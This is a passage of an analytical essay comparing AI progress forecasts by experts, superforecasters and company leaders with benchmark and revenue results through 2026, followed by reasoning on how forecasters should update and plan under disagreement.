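AI researchers were slower to revise their forecasts, and revised them by less. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Wording can't explain the drop, because even the version of the question that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both versions combined in 2022. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks on the way to that goal changed much less, moving only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

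Some individual forecasts have also converged. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later between 2023 and early 2026 while Erdil's moved earlier, though both have moved earlier since. The LEAP panel provides better evidence, because the same people answered the same question twice, nine months apart. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

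| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Most people hardly changed their forecasts. About 15% raised theirs by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by more than one level after seeing the same nine months of news.

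### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours makes the strongest recent case that results have shown who was wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and mostly only company leaders were too optimistic. He compares published forecasts, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel, with the latest results:

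| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average panellist | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
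| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three were within the ranges he had given or on course to be, and two were much too slow. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. He had often assumed that progress would fall about halfway back to its pace before 2024, and it didn't. He had also thought about test scores in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. (In log-odds, these rises are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.)

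The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Todd thinks it probably has, though formal validation could take several years.

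Todd says it would have worked well to assume that company leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months. He calls the leaders only a little too optimistic, but taking up to three times as long matters a lot for longer forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If that also takes up to three times as long, it could arrive as late as the start of 2034.

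Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. The mistake he now admits to supports his side of that argument. He also picked the maths question out of a long survey. The 2023 edition covered 39 tasks, including installing the wiring in a new house, and a surprising result in maths doesn't show that the researchers' forecasts for the other tasks were wrong.

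The timing of his scoring also makes underestimates easier to find. Most of the questions run to the end of 2026, and he scored them in October, when a forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high. For example, Todd suspects that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies was too optimistic, but he can't count it as a miss until the year ends. The timing can't explain a score of 94% where he had forecast 32%, but it may exaggerate how one-sided the errors were.

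Another group did much better. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, mostly recruited on X and through a monthly newsletter, half of whom expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too low on a test of machine-learning research, 13 points too low on computer use, 20 points too low on cybersecurity and seven points too high on fixing software. They also expected the combined revenue of three leading companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. So it is not true that "almost everyone" underestimated progress on benchmarks, at least among people who already took fast progress seriously.

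In the same survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of results showed that most of these forecasters understood benchmarks well, but not whose date for human-level AI was better.

### What the expert panel missed

The LEAP panel's most obvious miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards.

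That score means five problems out of 15, which fits a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 58%. The problems also change from one quarter to the next, so later scores may not be comparable. One reader noted that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two. Luck could also have helped, because a model that can solve 14% of such problems will get at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and companies release many models. But the question asks for the best score on record, so panellists should have allowed for lucky results. The 53% that Todd reports makes luck an unlikely explanation, though it may come from a different set of problems.

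By May 2026, the record for METR's 80% time horizon had nearly reached the panel's forecast for the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On 8 May METR recorded 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four fifths of the growth that experts had expected over eight months came in less than three weeks.

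These forecasts look like extrapolations of METR's older trend, in which the time horizon doubles every 207 days. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours grows to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. With the 131-day doubling time, it grows to 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. Starting from the May result, even the older trend reaches almost seven hours by the end of December.

The experts seem to expect a sharp slowdown after 2026. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean doubling only about once every three years, although the two medians may come from different people. The older trend would reach eight hours by early 2027. The date when the horizon reaches eight hours is a better test than most, because people who expect the trend to continue predict an earlier date than people who don't,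 and the result should be known soon.

### Late dates that survived

In the same spring survey, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs. Both dates assume that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. If we include the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by then, the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance falls in the late 2050s.

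Even so, superforecasters' odds of AGI by the late 2040s have roughly doubled since the 2022 tournament, from 1:3 to 2:3, although the definition and some of the forecasters have changed. According to 80,000 Hours, the 2022 forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on Metaculus's definition. The later estimate is 40% (half of 80%).

The panel's demanding definition explains some of the gap between its forecasts and earlier ones. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives this a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI under the panel's definition but not under his. He also expects a delay, with a median of about ten years, before AI actually does half of those jobs. Adding the two medians gives a crude estimate of 2044. A panellist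 who doesn't count AI as AGI until it is visibly doing people's jobs could share Alexander's view of the technology and still give a date in the 2040s.

### When a missed forecast should change the date

A forecaster can be badly wrong about a benchmark and still have little reason to change his AGI forecast. Suppose forecaster B gave AGI by 2035 a 10% chance. He also gave AI a 15% chance of near-perfect FrontierMath scores by 2026 if AGI was coming by 2035, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The scores surprise him because he gave them only about a 10% chance overall. But the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so his probability of AGI by 2035 should rise only from 10% to 14%.

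Four such surprises would bring B to 36% if they were independent. They probably aren't, because a single mistake about the trend, like the one Todd admits to, can make a dozen forecasts wrong. B can fairly point this out, but he then has to correct the mistake in his next forecasts.

If B used to cite low benchmark scores as a sign that AGI was far away, he can't reasonably dismiss high scores now. Erdil is in a better position because he had already argued that benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI, and he has also moved his median date somewhat earlier.

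B can also check how long his date implies the remaining work will take. Suppose he had expected near-perfect FrontierMath scores in 2030 and AGI 20 years later, in 2050. The scores arrived in 2026, so if he keeps 2050, he now thinks the remaining work will take 24 years. He may have learned that the test required less general ability than he thought. But if AI becomes good at mathematics, coding and computer use earlier than he expected, and each time he lengthens his estimate of the remaining work by the same number of years, his date no longer depends on any evidence about AI.

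A sceptic may also accept the technical results but question their economic effects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but he separates this from the prediction that AI will transform the world, and asks where the growth and job losses are. The distinction is fair, but Todd points out that most forecasters didn't expect large effects on output or employment by now, so the absence of these effects is only weak evidence against people with early dates. Hanania also asks how much longer we have to wait, and his argument would be easier to test if he named a date himself.

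Fast progress can move a forecast later if the forecaster had expected even faster progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calls it unlikely that AI will manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and lowers the chance of fully automated AI research by then. The author also saw a reasonable case that the same results made automation by 2033 more likely, because METR's trend had become more dependable, but didn't think this outweighed the evidence of slower progress than expected. Sceptics surprised by the benchmarks should give up some of their latest dates, while forecasters like this one give up some of their earliest, so the same results bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

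### Planning before the dispute ends

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that most people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by spreading their probability over a wide range of dates rather than picking a side. Someone with a narrow range must think that equally well-informed people are unlikely to see the matter more clearly, but Ord reckons they do half the time. Many experts are also very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo's 80% range for AI as good as top experts ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's range for AI that transforms the world runs from three to a hundred years.

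The argument is weaker if some experts have forecast more accurately than others. Todd's table suggests that people who expected fast progress should get more weight on near-term questions. There is less reason to favour anyone on the date of human-level AI, since Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected it early and people who expected it late.

Ord also thinks some of the disagreement is only apparent. If one person says AI could transform the world within a few years and another says it will more likely take ten or twenty, both statements are true on his distribution.

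Ord argues that a minister who hears that experts are unsure should not simply plan for whichever date she likes, just as a mayor should not ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Nor should she wait for the experts to agree, because they may do so only when it is too late to prepare. He wants governments to prepare more for early dates than the probabilities alone would suggest. But he thinks people who work on AI safety may already be neglecting projects that take five years or more. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

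A and B can use the same reasoning without settling their dispute. Suppose each must choose between a short project and one that pays off at the end of 2031, and that rapid progress before then would make the long project worthless. A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, so she should count the long project at 60% of its value. B gives it a 5% chance and should count the project at 95%. A should then choose the long project if it would otherwise be worth at least 1.67 times as much as the short one, and B should choose it if it would be worth at least 1.05 times as much. They will choose differently only if the long project would be worth between 1.05 and 1.67 times as much. If it would be worth three times as much, both should choose it despite their disagreement about AI.

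Two forecasters can give the same broad range of dates and still disagree about much of what to do this decade. Both might give an 80% range of 2028 to 2070, while one puts half of her probability before 2032 and the other puts half of his after 2050. Even forecasters with identical distributions can hold different theories and favor different policies, and a government can't choose between those policies by averaging their dates. Someone who fears a sudden takeoff inside one company will want inspectors there, while someone who expects AI to spread slowly may care more about how hospitals and employers use it.

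Broad forecasts are also hard to test. Ord's one in five chance for the next five years is consistent with either outcome. Forecasters can make such forecasts easier to test by explaining each part of the range, as Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten. His early dates depend on AI speeding up its own development. His later dates allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028, or for AI that can't keep learning on the job, and those after 2045 cover the possibility that he is wrong about everything. If the shortage comes and progress hardly slows, he should move some probability to earlier dates.
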